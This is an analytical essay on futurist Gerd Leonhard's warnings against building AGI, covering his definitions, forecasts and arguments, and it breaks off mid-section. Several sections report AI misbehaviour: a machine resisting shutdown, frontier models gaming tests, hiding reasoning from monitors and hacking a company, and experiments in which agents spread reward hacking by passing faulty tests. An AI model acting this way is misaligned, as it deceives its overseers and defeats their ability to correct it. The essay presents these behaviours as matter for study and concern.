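# Gerd Leonhard's warnings about artificial general intelligence and the AGI race

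## Who is Gerd Leonhard, and how did his warnings change after ChatGPT?

Gerd Leonhard (born 1961 in Bonn) is a German futurist, author and keynote speaker who lives in Zurich. As a futurist, he follows technical and social trends and tells audiences where they may lead. His best-known book is *Technology vs. Humanity* (2016). Since 2023 he has mainly argued that people should use artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool but not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless the world first agrees on strict conditions.

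He came to the subject from outside computer science. He was a musician and producer, then an internet entrepreneur in the United States, and became a professional futurist in 2001, according to the biography accompanying Renner and Leonhard's *Wake Up, Damned Of The Earth!*, an essay on the website of the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. The consultancy Westernacher, in *The future of AI, Global Collaboration, New Economic Logic*, lists him as a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts and a visiting professor at Fundação Dom Cabral, a Brazilian business school. He also advises companies and governments, according to Müller (2025) in *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät*, an interview for a supplement of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

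### The terms he uses

Leonhard takes his definition of AGI from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His slides for *Beyond AI*, a 2025 talk in Cyprus, define AGI as autonomous systems that surpass human capabilities in the majority of economically valuable tasks. Such systems need not have feelings or consciousness. An earlier slide deck, *AI Futures* (2024), also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who describes AGI as AI that matches or beats a human expert at solving basically any problem, except for physical action. A system could meet one definition but not the other, because Bengio's requires expert performance on nearly everything except physical work, while OpenAI's requires only a majority of tasks and doesn't exempt physical ones. The meaning of a prediction that AGI is five years away therefore depends on which definition the speaker is using.

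Superintelligence is a step further. Leonhard uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, including scientific creativity and social skill.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. Leonhard illustrates why this is hard with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. A capable AI system may likewise follow an instruction literally and defeat its purpose.

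An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Leonhard uses the word "existential" more loosely than specialists do, even applying it to digital ethics in *2025 Topics*, the brochure of his talks for that year. But when he applies it to AGI, he usually means it in the strict sense, as a mistake from which nobody recovers.

### Before ChatGPT

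*Technology vs. Humanity* is a humanist book, and only partly about AI. Leonhard summarized it in a February 2019 article for Forbes, which he reposted as *Read Gerd's latest piece for Forbes*. He insisted that the book's title was not a prediction and called himself "a hopeful optimist". He feared that people would rely on machines until they forgot how to do things for themselves. He pointed to airline pilots, who by his account spend less than three minutes of an average American flight actually flying, and to implants that might connect brains to the internet. He thought such a connection would feel like a superpower at first, but that people might soon be unable to function without it. He contrasted algorithms with "androrithms", his word for the human qualities that technology should never replace, such as empathy and intuition. He advised people to embrace technology without becoming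 it.

Leonhard was already reading about the more drastic worry in November 2015, before the book came out. That month he recommended *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article on Bostrom's warning about an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. He called the article a "must read" and quoted Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

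Little of that alarm appeared in his open letter to the Partnership on AI, through which Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM meant to discuss the responsible use of the technology. In the October 2016 version, Leonhard addressed its leading figures by first name and complained that hardly anyone oversaw what their companies could do with the world's data. In January 2017 he revised the text as *Open letter to the Partnership on AI (take 2)*, in which he imagined machines with an IQ of 50,000. He asked what would become of privacy and free will, and who was "mission control for humanity", a phrase he has used ever since. The letter does not use the term AGI. Leonhard welcomed the partnership and wanted the companies to accept a code of digital ethics.

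AGI first appears by name in Leonhard's warnings in 2018. The Goethe-Institut essay is undated, but Leonhard's own site has a nearly identical version, *Technology, Humanity, AI… and The Future of Politics*, signed "Zürich/Berlin August 2, 2018", with a note that it first ran in the newspaper *Die Welt*. He wrote it with Tim Renner, a music producer and Social Democrat who had been Berlin's state secretary for culture. Most of the essay is about how Europe's centre-left has failed to offer a hopeful account of technology. But near the end, the two men call for socially and legally binding frameworks on AI, "particularly AGI", modelled on the moratoria on chemical and nuclear weapons, and warn against waiting for another Hiroshima. By the time of the Forbes article half a year later, Leonhard wanted states to regulate AGI by treaty, as they do nuclear weapons.

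These were passing remarks, and in conversation he could leave the matter out altogether, as he did in a podcast with Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View. By then the book was out in more than ten languages. The podcast was about what happens to human agency in an economy that prizes efficiency above everything. Petervan, a colleague at Leonhard's agency, stressed in a summary that it was not about "the usual killer robots and singularity stuff". One example in the summary is that there must be a more efficient way to distribute Christmas presents than laying them under a tree, but we may not want it.

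An essay for Thrive Global, undated but later than the 2016 book, helps explain why AGI could stay in the background. Leonhard wrote that about 95 per cent of what companies presented as AI was only "intelligent assistance", software that helps people with tasks while people keep the decisions. He expected it to change society more than the internet had, and to eliminate many jobs for a time, but he thought truly existential risk began only with AGI. He did not expect the balance to shift "until quantum computers are here". He was wrong that the shift had to wait for quantum computing, since the large language models behind ChatGPT run on conventional chips.

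His strongest early statement against AGI came eighteen months before ChatGPT, so his objection did not originate in the excitement of 2023. In *Too much of a good thing can be a very bad thing* (2021), Leonhard wrote that some things "should never be tried" because their consequences may be irreversible. He listed the pursuit of AGI first, followed by geo-engineering and editing the human genome, and proposed new non-proliferation treaties for all three. But he also called them "magical opportunities" and said that each could turn out to be heaven or hell, which makes the prohibition less firm than it first sounds.

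### After ChatGPT

Leonhard's first response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was about media. The announcement for his livestream of 30 January 2023, *Here is the video from my very special GerdTalks live-stream show*, lists biased answers, text that passes for human writing and disinformation in elections. It calls the new systems "stochastic parrots", a critics' term for programs that string likely words together without understanding them. It doesn't mention AGI. The wording is weak evidence of what he was thinking, since ChatGPT wrote the announcement and Leonhard only modified it, but his other page from these months suggests a similar focus. *Some of Gerd Leonhard's recent videos on ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), last updated in May, says the pitfalls of generative AI could resemble those of social media, "but 500x as bad". He gives no basis for the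 figure. His resource page *Artificial Intelligence Futures* lists a second livestream on ChatGPT and generative AI, held on 22 February.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Leonhard quoted a passage on his blog that asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". He added no comment, and the post does not show that he signed the letter. He evidently thought it important, because he gave it a scene in the film he was making.

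By summer his emphasis had shifted to AGI. He titled his newsletter of 24 July *All out on AI* (2023). His list of posts shows that on 18 August he wrote about a report on AGI from the Millennium Project, a futures research think tank. Three days later he premiered "Look Up Now", a 24-minute film mixing documentary and fiction. In *My new film LookUpNow!* (2023), he summarised its message as a warning that people should welcome smart machines but not try to build generally intelligent ones, and he no longer included genome editing and geo-engineering in that warning.

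Leonhard also described AGI as getting closer. In June 2024, introducing a new keynote video, he wrote of "quickly approaching AGI scenarios". A month later he gave two livestreams on AGI alone. He wrote in *Announcing 2 free Livestream events on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2024) that building AGI was an existential risk that private companies should neither take nor govern by themselves, and he asked for an "AGI-Non-Proliferation-Agreement". The slides of *AI Futures*, from the same month, carry the title "Embrace IA and AI BUT HALT AGI ?" and show "5 YEARS TO AGI?" three times.

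The question marks are his, and they fit his position in 2024, which was a conditional no. The description of the recorded livestream *AGI By 2030* gives it as "NO, unless we're all on the same page". His firmness also varied with his audience. In *The Good Future* (2024), a deck for a symposium of the business analysts HFS Research, he reduced the demand to "QUESTION AGI". That deck links to a news story of 11 July 2024, so it can hardly be an early draft of a view that he later hardened. Two decks are too few to prove that he softens the message for corporate clients, but they are what one would expect if he did.

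The 2025 brochure is similarly uneven. In one talk he offers to confront "the very real threats of Artificial General Intelligence"; in another AGI "might pose a serious conundrum"; in a third he says today's chatbots can barely book a meeting without crashing. That last remark was soon out of date, and *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Explained*, of 28 September 2026, starts from AI agents, which act towards a goal as well as answering questions, and treats loss of control over them as a present problem. Even there he allows that some of the companies' warnings may be "doom marketing".

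In January 2017 Leonhard used a thought experiment about a machine with an IQ of 50,000 to ask technology companies for better ethics. In November 2025 he brought up the same machine with Müller and said that we should not build it, because we would have no chance of undoing it. (The figure has no technical meaning, since IQ scores rank people against other people and no test could yield such a result.) He still asks the question he put to the Partnership on AI, about who controls a technology this powerful and on whose behalf, and his demand for treaties dates from 2018. From 2023 on, however, he devotes whole talks to AGI, which he had previously listed among other risky technologies. He expects it within years and asks for a halt.

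Leonhard still talks about other subjects. On 6 December 2026 he posted an account of the keynote he had given in Barcelona the month before. One of its central arguments was that if AI does the work, all citizens must own some of the AI.

### How his forecasts have fared

Leonhard reviewed his own record twice in 2026, using AI models to score it both times. The first review, *Technology vs Humanity Gerd Leonhard Reality Check, 10 years*, covers his 2016 book. The second, *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Mercedes Benz 2016 Audit Review*, covers a talk he gave to Mercedes-Benz's van division in Stuttgart in September 2016.

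| Forecast of 2016 | Verdict of the AI models | Evidence they gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will routinely outpace human scientists | Hit | The 2024 Nobel Prizes for neural networks and protein folding |
| Digital copies of a person will imitate their speech and thought by 2022 | Hit | Commercial "AI twins" on sale in 2026 |
| Brain implants will start to spread globally by 2024 | Miss | Implants remain medical devices in small trials |
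| Automation will force a universal basic income in at least 12 countries | Miss | "Too optimistic / not yet" |
| Drones will deliver goods | Hit | Millions of commercial deliveries |
| Within five to seven years people may never drive without a computer in charge | Partial | Robotaxis in large cities, but only driver assistance in most private cars |
| Drivers may charge an electric car once a month | Counted within a "major hit" on electric vehicles | Weekly or daily charging is still standard |

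The marking is generous. The Nobel prizes went to people, for methods and tools, which is weak evidence that machines routinely outpace scientists. The "AI twin" forecast is marked "spot on", although it named 2022 and the evidence comes from 2026. Monthly charging did not happen. Leonhard himself warns that in many cases the models could not tell his own forecasts from those he had quoted, and he calls the results "at least partly obfuscated". The results still suggest that he was better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how soon the public would adopt them or how governments would respond. None of the forecasts in the table concerns AGI, so they are little help in judging whether he is right to fear it.

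### What the record can bear

Nearly everything known about Leonhard's views on AGI comes from Leonhard, and he sells talks on the subject. In the 2025 brochure, a booking link follows every topic. Petervan's summary of the Azhar podcast ends by saying that clients can now hire both men as a package. In the 2017 letter, Leonhard disclosed that he had given talks for almost all of the companies he was addressing. A speaker gains when the audience feels there is an emergency, but the firms that pay for keynotes are mostly buyers and sellers of AI, and few of them want to hear that the industry should stop. Leonhard was also asking for binding rules on AGI in 2018, when far fewer clients would have paid to hear about it.

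A greater difficulty is that Leonhard often argues by quoting other people. In *AI Futures*, much of the case against AGI consists of quotations from Bengio, Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the software engineer Bill Joy. One slide presents the opposite view, that regulators should not prioritize existential risk. Readers often have to infer which of these passages he endorses, and how fully.

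Leonhard's AGI views have received little independent scrutiny. Müller comes closest, pressing him in an interview on whether the genie is already out of the bottle and whether global rules are an illusion. That interview appeared in a sponsored supplement that the newspaper's content-marketing arm and conference business produced together.

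## Where does he draw the line between useful AI and AGI?

Leonhard summed up his position on one slide of his July 2024 keynote as "IA: Yes", "AI: Yes, but" and "AGI: NO, unless". IA means intelligent assistance, and "unless" refers to conditions the whole world would have to accept first.

| Term | His answer | Definition on his slides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IA | Yes | "Smarter software" for cognification, augmentation, virtualisation and automation | A program that translates or summarises a document |
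| AI | Yes, but | Computers that turn information and data into knowledge | A program that predicts the shape of a protein |
| AGI | No, unless | Autonomous systems that surpass people at most economically valuable tasks (OpenAI's wording) | A system that does the work of a whole organisation |

Leonhard's October 2025 slides listed the four nouns under IA without explaining them. He explained them two months later in an interview, Siemens Xcelerator Community's *The Good Future of AI is Human Augmentation, Not Replacement* (2025). Cognification means using AI to find information and work faster. Augmentation extends what a person can do, as translation software does. Virtualisation means testing ideas on a simulation, such as a digital twin of a factory. Automation hands the task to the machine, and Leonhard called it "highly overrated" because it is so hard to do well. He estimated that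 the other three make up about 80 per cent of AI's real value.

Leonhard defines AI as something that turns data into knowledge, a definition he credits to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It is too broad to distinguish one category of AI from another, since it fits both a translation program and an AGI. In practice, "AI: Yes, but" covers everything that is more than an assistant and less than AGI. His fullest explanation of the "but" is a slogan from the October 2025 deck, "pursue magic, deter the manic, ban the toxic", which sorts uses of AI by their effects rather than by how the system works.

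Leonhard adds three working maxims on the slides he showed to HFS Research in 2024. He told his audience to pursue "competence not consciousness", to treat AI systems as "tools not 'friends'", and always to keep humans in the loop, so that a person checks what a system does before it takes effect. He was already illustrating the point about friends in a talk described in *AI ethics and the fate of humanity* (2016), by Singapore's media authority, IMDA. He showed a phone assistant that responded to a user who said he would jump off a bridge by telling him it had found four bridges nearby. In the Siemens interview he said that about a fifth of ChatGPT's users consult it on therapy and personal questions, which he called "utterly stupid". So even an assistant, the category he approves without reservation, can do harm when people ask it for something other than help with a task.

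### Can machines think, and does it matter?

On 3 October 2026, Leonhard restated the distinction behind his maxim about consciousness in *Gerd Leonhard Humanity Technology Where We Stand on AI*. He wrote that intelligence is about solving problems, while consciousness is about "feeling, sensing, and being". He thinks it is a basic mistake to expect very intelligent machines to eventually become conscious, although they may simulate aspects of consciousness. In a podcast, he also distinguished computational intelligence from emotional, social and bodily intelligence, and said that AI is not intelligent in the human sense.

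If he is right about this, a laboratory could fully follow the maxim "competence not consciousness" and still build AGI, because OpenAI defines AGI only by competence.

In 2024 Leonhard went further and denied machines abilities as well as feelings, telling HFS Research that they don't think, understand, imagine, have hunches or care. *Humans and Machines*, his October 2024 deck, repeated the list. The mathematics of 2026 is a hard test for that list, since new mathematics seems to require most of what is on it.

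On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check, in which all 175,187 files compiled. He found that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms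 (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A proof can be correct without being imaginative, since a computer can settle some questions by checking cases one by one. Mathematicians did not expect that to work here. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a link found between fields that nobody had connected. Nobody can yet identify the new idea with confidence. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Alpöge also worked on the proof with Claude, so some of the ideas may be his.

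An earlier result gives a cleaner view of what the machine contributed. In August, Anthropic reported that a request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis had led Claude to a different theorem about the same function, as an unintended by-product. Claude wrote the paper itself. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". (The headline held good for about three months.)

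Leonhard's 2024 claim about imagination is now false if "imagine" means coming up with an idea that a hard problem needs and that experts had not had. If it means having an inner experience of picturing something, no theorem could refute the claim, but an audience learns nothing from it about what machines will be able to do. Leonhard has been moving towards the second reading. By December 2025 he was telling Siemens that machines are "very bad at imagination", which is a matter of degree. On 2 October 2026, seven weeks before the Riemann proof, he granted in *AI Is Getting Smarter. But Is Humanity Getting Wiser?* that machines generate knowledge, solve problems and increasingly act on our behalf.

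Leonhard's warning about AGI doesn't depend on the stronger claim, for reasons Yoshua Bengio gives in a long passage that Leonhard included in his July 2024 slides. Bengio finds statements such as "AIs cannot have true intelligence" unconvincing. He accepts that machines process information differently from people, but calls this "a distraction" in a conversation about catastrophic risk, because what matters is what the AI can achieve. A system that feels nothing can still take over work or pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

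The stronger claim, that machines can't understand or imagine, works against the warning about AGI because it gives listeners a good reason to think AGI is far away and not to worry about it. The claim better supports Leonhard's other argument, that people should not give up friendship, care or judgement to software, because in those roles it matters a great deal whether the machine is conscious, even if its imitation is perfect.

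### An accountant's assistant

An example of software that gradually takes on more tasks makes it easier to see whether the rule can be applied. Suppose a firm gives its accountant an AI assistant that reads the invoices, proposes an entry for each and drafts the quarterly tax return. The accountant corrects the draft and files it. This is intelligent assistance on any reading of the rule, because a person still makes every important decision.

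Next the firm lets the assistant file the return itself. Leonhard's two accounts of IA disagree about whether this still counts as IA. In his older essay for Thrive Global, people keep the decisions, so the assistant stops being IA once it files a return that nobody chose to send. His October 2025 definition includes automation among the four things IA does, so the filing could still count. One way to reconcile them is to ask who exercised judgement. An accountant who tells the software to file on the last day of every quarter has made that decision in advance. But if the software also decides whether a dinner in Milan was a business expense, it is making a decision that used to be hers.

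Keeping her in the loop does not settle the matter either. If she must approve all four hundred entries a day and the assistant is nearly always right, after a month she will be clicking "approve" without reading, and will no longer be deciding anything. Leonhard's July 2024 deck includes a description of this problem, which he credits to Bill Joy's 2000 essay. Joy was quoting the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it would have to accept their decisions, because those decisions brought better results than people's own.

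Finally, the assistant runs the department, choosing which debts to write off, answering the auditors and assigning tasks to other AI agents. It is no longer IA, but it isn't AGI either, because OpenAI's definition requires a system to do most economically valuable work and this one does a single occupation. It belongs under "AI: Yes, but", along with most of the agents that companies are now building, and the rule gives the least guidance there. Leonhard seems to know this, as one of the HFS slides reads "Tool! Agent? Creator?", with question marks for everything beyond a tool.

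His view of agents depends on what they control. In the October 2026 piece he called it "the peak of confusion" to give autonomous agents authority over the electric grid, financial systems or weapons. None of those agents would have to be AGI, so he is applying a different test here, weighing a system's freedom against the damage it could do. By that test, a small firm's bookkeeping agent may be tolerable, while an equally clever agent at a power company is not. This test is more useful than the three-part rule, though he has never worked it out in the same detail.

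The distinction is also hard to apply because "IA" describes how people use a system, while "AGI" describes what the system can do. The firm only changed the permissions at each step and never needed new software. A regulator could inspect an office and find only assistance, even if the model in use would meet the definition of AGI once somebody let it act on its own.

### How near is OpenAI's definition?

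The Riemann proof is a poor guide to how much paid work machines can do. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to what OpenAI's definition describes. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video games and data analysis, mostly collected from people who sell their services on the platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

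An AI agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Since the agent does the whole job from the brief, the index also shows how often a firm could go without human involvement until the work is done.

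In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent, which was good support for Leonhard's remark, two months later, that automation is overrated because it is difficult. That support had weakened by November 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3 per cent for the model of that name, compared with 17.9 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

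A model could pass 50 per cent on the index and still not be AGI, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not show that AI is most of the way to the "majority" in OpenAI's definition. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They kept 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They also counted matching the professional as a success, whereas OpenAI's definition requires systems to surpass people. Still, scores are clearly rising, and the speed is more striking because these are whole jobs that customers had paid for, many of them in design and audio-visual work, far from the mathematics and coding at which models first excelled.

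### Aguirre's three properties

Like Leonhard, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants useful tools without AGI, but he draws the line more carefully. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is acting without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it performs them. He sees the danger in systems that combine high levels of all three, which he says only humans have done until now. A Go program that can beat every human player lacks generality because it can only play Go, and a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject lacks autonomy because it waits for instructions.

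Aguirre's scheme gives engineers something to adjust, which Leonhard's labels don't. The firm in the example could use an accounting agent that works unsupervised but can only do accounting, or a general model that knows tax law, contracts and programming but is used only for drafting. Both can be acceptable under Aguirre's scheme, and his category of "Tool AI" expressly includes competent agents if they are narrow and controllable. The problem arises if the firm puts the general model in charge of the department, because a system that can run the accounts could also write software or negotiate with suppliers, with nobody checking what it does. The scheme also makes the argument about consciousness unnecessary, since Aguirre notes that this combination does not clearly require sentience.

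Aguirre's threshold for full AGI is much higher than OpenAI's. He requires a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. A machine could surpass people at most paid work and still fall short. He therefore also names lower grades, including an "expert-competitive" AI that does most tasks as well as a human expert but has limited autonomy. Anyone who used his definition instead of Leonhard's would have to say at which grade the prohibition starts.

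Aguirre also doesn't put a number on "high" for any of the three properties, although he proposes limits on computing power as a practical substitute. He describes his categories as points on continuous spectra. Autonomy is the hardest of the three to define because it depends so much on what people build around a model. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping other software around it. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, and it offers the same model to ordinary subscribers, who may only want a document summarized.

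## Why does he think AGI and the race to build it are dangerous?

Leonhard makes five arguments against AGI, some of them borrowed. Two are that nobody could undo a superintelligence and that nobody could control one. Two more are about the companies and states racing to build AGI. The fifth is about what AI could do to people's work and influence even if no machine ever harms anyone directly.

### No second try

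Two consecutive slides that Leonhard showed in July 2024 read "No second chance" and "You don't get to TRY AGAIN". Engineers normally make a technology safe by trial and error. Early aircraft crashed, people examined the wreckage, and later aircraft crashed less often. That method requires survivors who can still change the design, and Leonhard fears that a superintelligence would leave none. He was already using this argument in 2021 against genome editing and geo-engineering. He credits nobody for it, but Bostrom had made it before him.

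Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious without making one more likely. It also doesn't explain why people couldn't switch off a machine that had turned out badly. Leonhard relies on Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom for that explanation.

### The machine that fetches coffee

On his slides, Leonhard quotes Russell's example of a machine that is told to fetch the coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. If it is capable enough to foresee this, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Almost any other task would give it the same reason.

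Bostrom argues that a machine with a harmless goal would have a reason to seek power as well as survival, because money, computing power and influence over people are useful for nearly every goal. It might then hurt people who were in its way, even without any ill will toward them.

Both arguments assume a machine that plans well ahead and pursues nothing except its goal. A machine that also gave enough weight to the instruction "stop" would have no reason to resist, so the dispute is about whether developers can reliably build one that does. An unattributed passage in Leonhard's slides is more sceptical, calling it "far from obvious" that AI is best thought of as an alien entity with its own agency.

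Recent news from the laboratories favours the pessimists on that point. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe they can safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they become better at gaming the tests. Another cause is that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training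 new models.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't say how many employees she means by "many". But neither company denied the account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Mills also says that unreleased models hacked at least one outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the reported behavior looks more like cheating than like Russell's machine protecting itself, but it suggests that developers don't yet know how to make a very capable model accept control.

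### The "AI Emergency"

Leonhard's own version of the loss-of-control argument does not depend on superintelligence. In *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Insights*, Leonhard (2026) describes an emergency caused by AI agents that act on people's behalf. One makes a mistake because it is misaligned or criminals have hacked it. The mistake spreads around the world before anyone understands what has happened, while governments and businesses are still deciding who is accountable.

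Two months later, Vaid (2026), of Harvard Business School, published experiments on something close to this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to give up and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. In most of the experiments, agents could also read their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

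| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Six neighbours in a network of 256 agents, none of them cheating | 2% |
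| Six neighbours in a network of 256 agents, at least one of them cheating | 44% |

The result for the AI reviewer is the most worrying, because catching the first cheater did not always stop others from cheating. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

The figures in the table all come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for about four fifths of the 20,111 agents in the 17 experiments. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern, some less strongly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The cheating did not last in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their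 second problem.

Vaid's results support Leonhard's claim that bad behaviour can spread among agents, and show that testing each agent alone would miss it. They give less support to the word "emergency", because warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 per cent, and the difference between Claude and the other models suggests that training can do much to prevent the problem.

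### Companies that ask to be stopped

Leonhard's third argument is that economic incentives work against safety. In the "AI Emergency" post, he wrote that safety is "simply not the top priority" of the frontier labs and that they want above all to dominate the market. In *The New Architecture of the World*, a 2025 keynote for the Spanish newspaper El País, he blamed an economic logic of profit, growth and power that puts company valuations before human well-being. He told Müller that banks, transport and oil are strictly regulated while AI is not, because of enormous economic pressure to leave it alone.

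The more careful version on his 2024 slides is Yoshua Bengio's. Bengio sees the problem in cases where profit and safety diverge, and gives as precedents the fossil-fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. (He places thalidomide "before the FDA", the American drug regulator. In fact the FDA existed and had declined to approve the drug, which makes it a better example of what a regulator can do.)

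On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Leonhard's argument does not predict this response from the labs. Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, with access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

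On 28 September, Leonhard wrote that the labs "will not be regulating themselves, that much is certain". The next day, they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to regulate themselves. He may still turn out to be right. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. Amodei had made another appeal on 30 November, suggesting independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases.

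A company that wanted only to dominate its market would be unlikely to ask for that unless it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, suspects this and calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. A simpler explanation is that a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others, so even one that sincerely puts safety first needs a law that binds them all. This explanation fits Leonhard's argument better than his own wording does. His claim that competition drives the labs is stronger than his claims about what their leaders care about, especially since Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

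### Is it "doom marketing"?

Leonhard sometimes dismisses AI companies' warnings as "doom marketing". A company that tells the public its product might be catastrophic is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Yet he opens the "AI Emergency" post with one of these warnings, Amodei's remark that AI could surpass nearly all humans at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. He calls this "either very good theatre" or an increasingly realistic existential threat, but doesn't say which he thinks it is. He then announces a keynote about the emergency.

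If Amodei's remark is just for show, it isn't evidence of an emergency, and if he means it, Leonhard will find it harder to claim that safety comes second at Anthropic. But a warning can be both good for business and true. It makes sense to set aside the labs' statements and look at evidence they had no interest in producing. Mills's sources spoke against their employers' commercial interests, Vaid does not work for a lab, and Hugging Face was the victim of a hack. Leonhard has a reasonable case without Amodei's remark, and he would do well to make it that way, because he sells talks about an emergency and is open to the same suspicion that his warnings serve his business.

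### A race that nobody survives

In November 2025, Leonhard told Müller that nobody would survive an arms race for superintelligence, but he did not explain how it would kill everyone. He thinks Europe's purchases of tanks and aircraft are a passing phase and that the real arms race is in cyberwarfare and AI. His slides again borrow the reasoning from Bengio, who treats the race as a coordination problem. Suppose two states would both prefer that nobody built an AGI that people can't control. Each fears that the other will build one first, and whichever spends longer on safety risks coming second, so both hurry. Bengio argues that if states could coordinate perfectly, they would not need to solve the alignment problem, because they could all refrain from the dangerous experiments.

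"Nobody survives" follows only if the winner loses control of what it has built. A winner that kept control might dominate everyone else, a separate danger that Bengio also mentions. A state that expects the winner to perish with the losers has good reason to stop, while one that expects the winner to rule has good reason to go faster. Leonhard's warning won't persuade the second state unless it accepts that the winner would lose control.

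The first reactions to the September proposals were not encouraging. China called the American labs' plan a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

### Is AI already speeding up its own progress?

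Leonhard also says the race is accelerating towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. This would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. Google DeepMind, one of the few organisations that can measure this effect in their own work, made two statements about it in autumn 2026 that are hard to reconcile.

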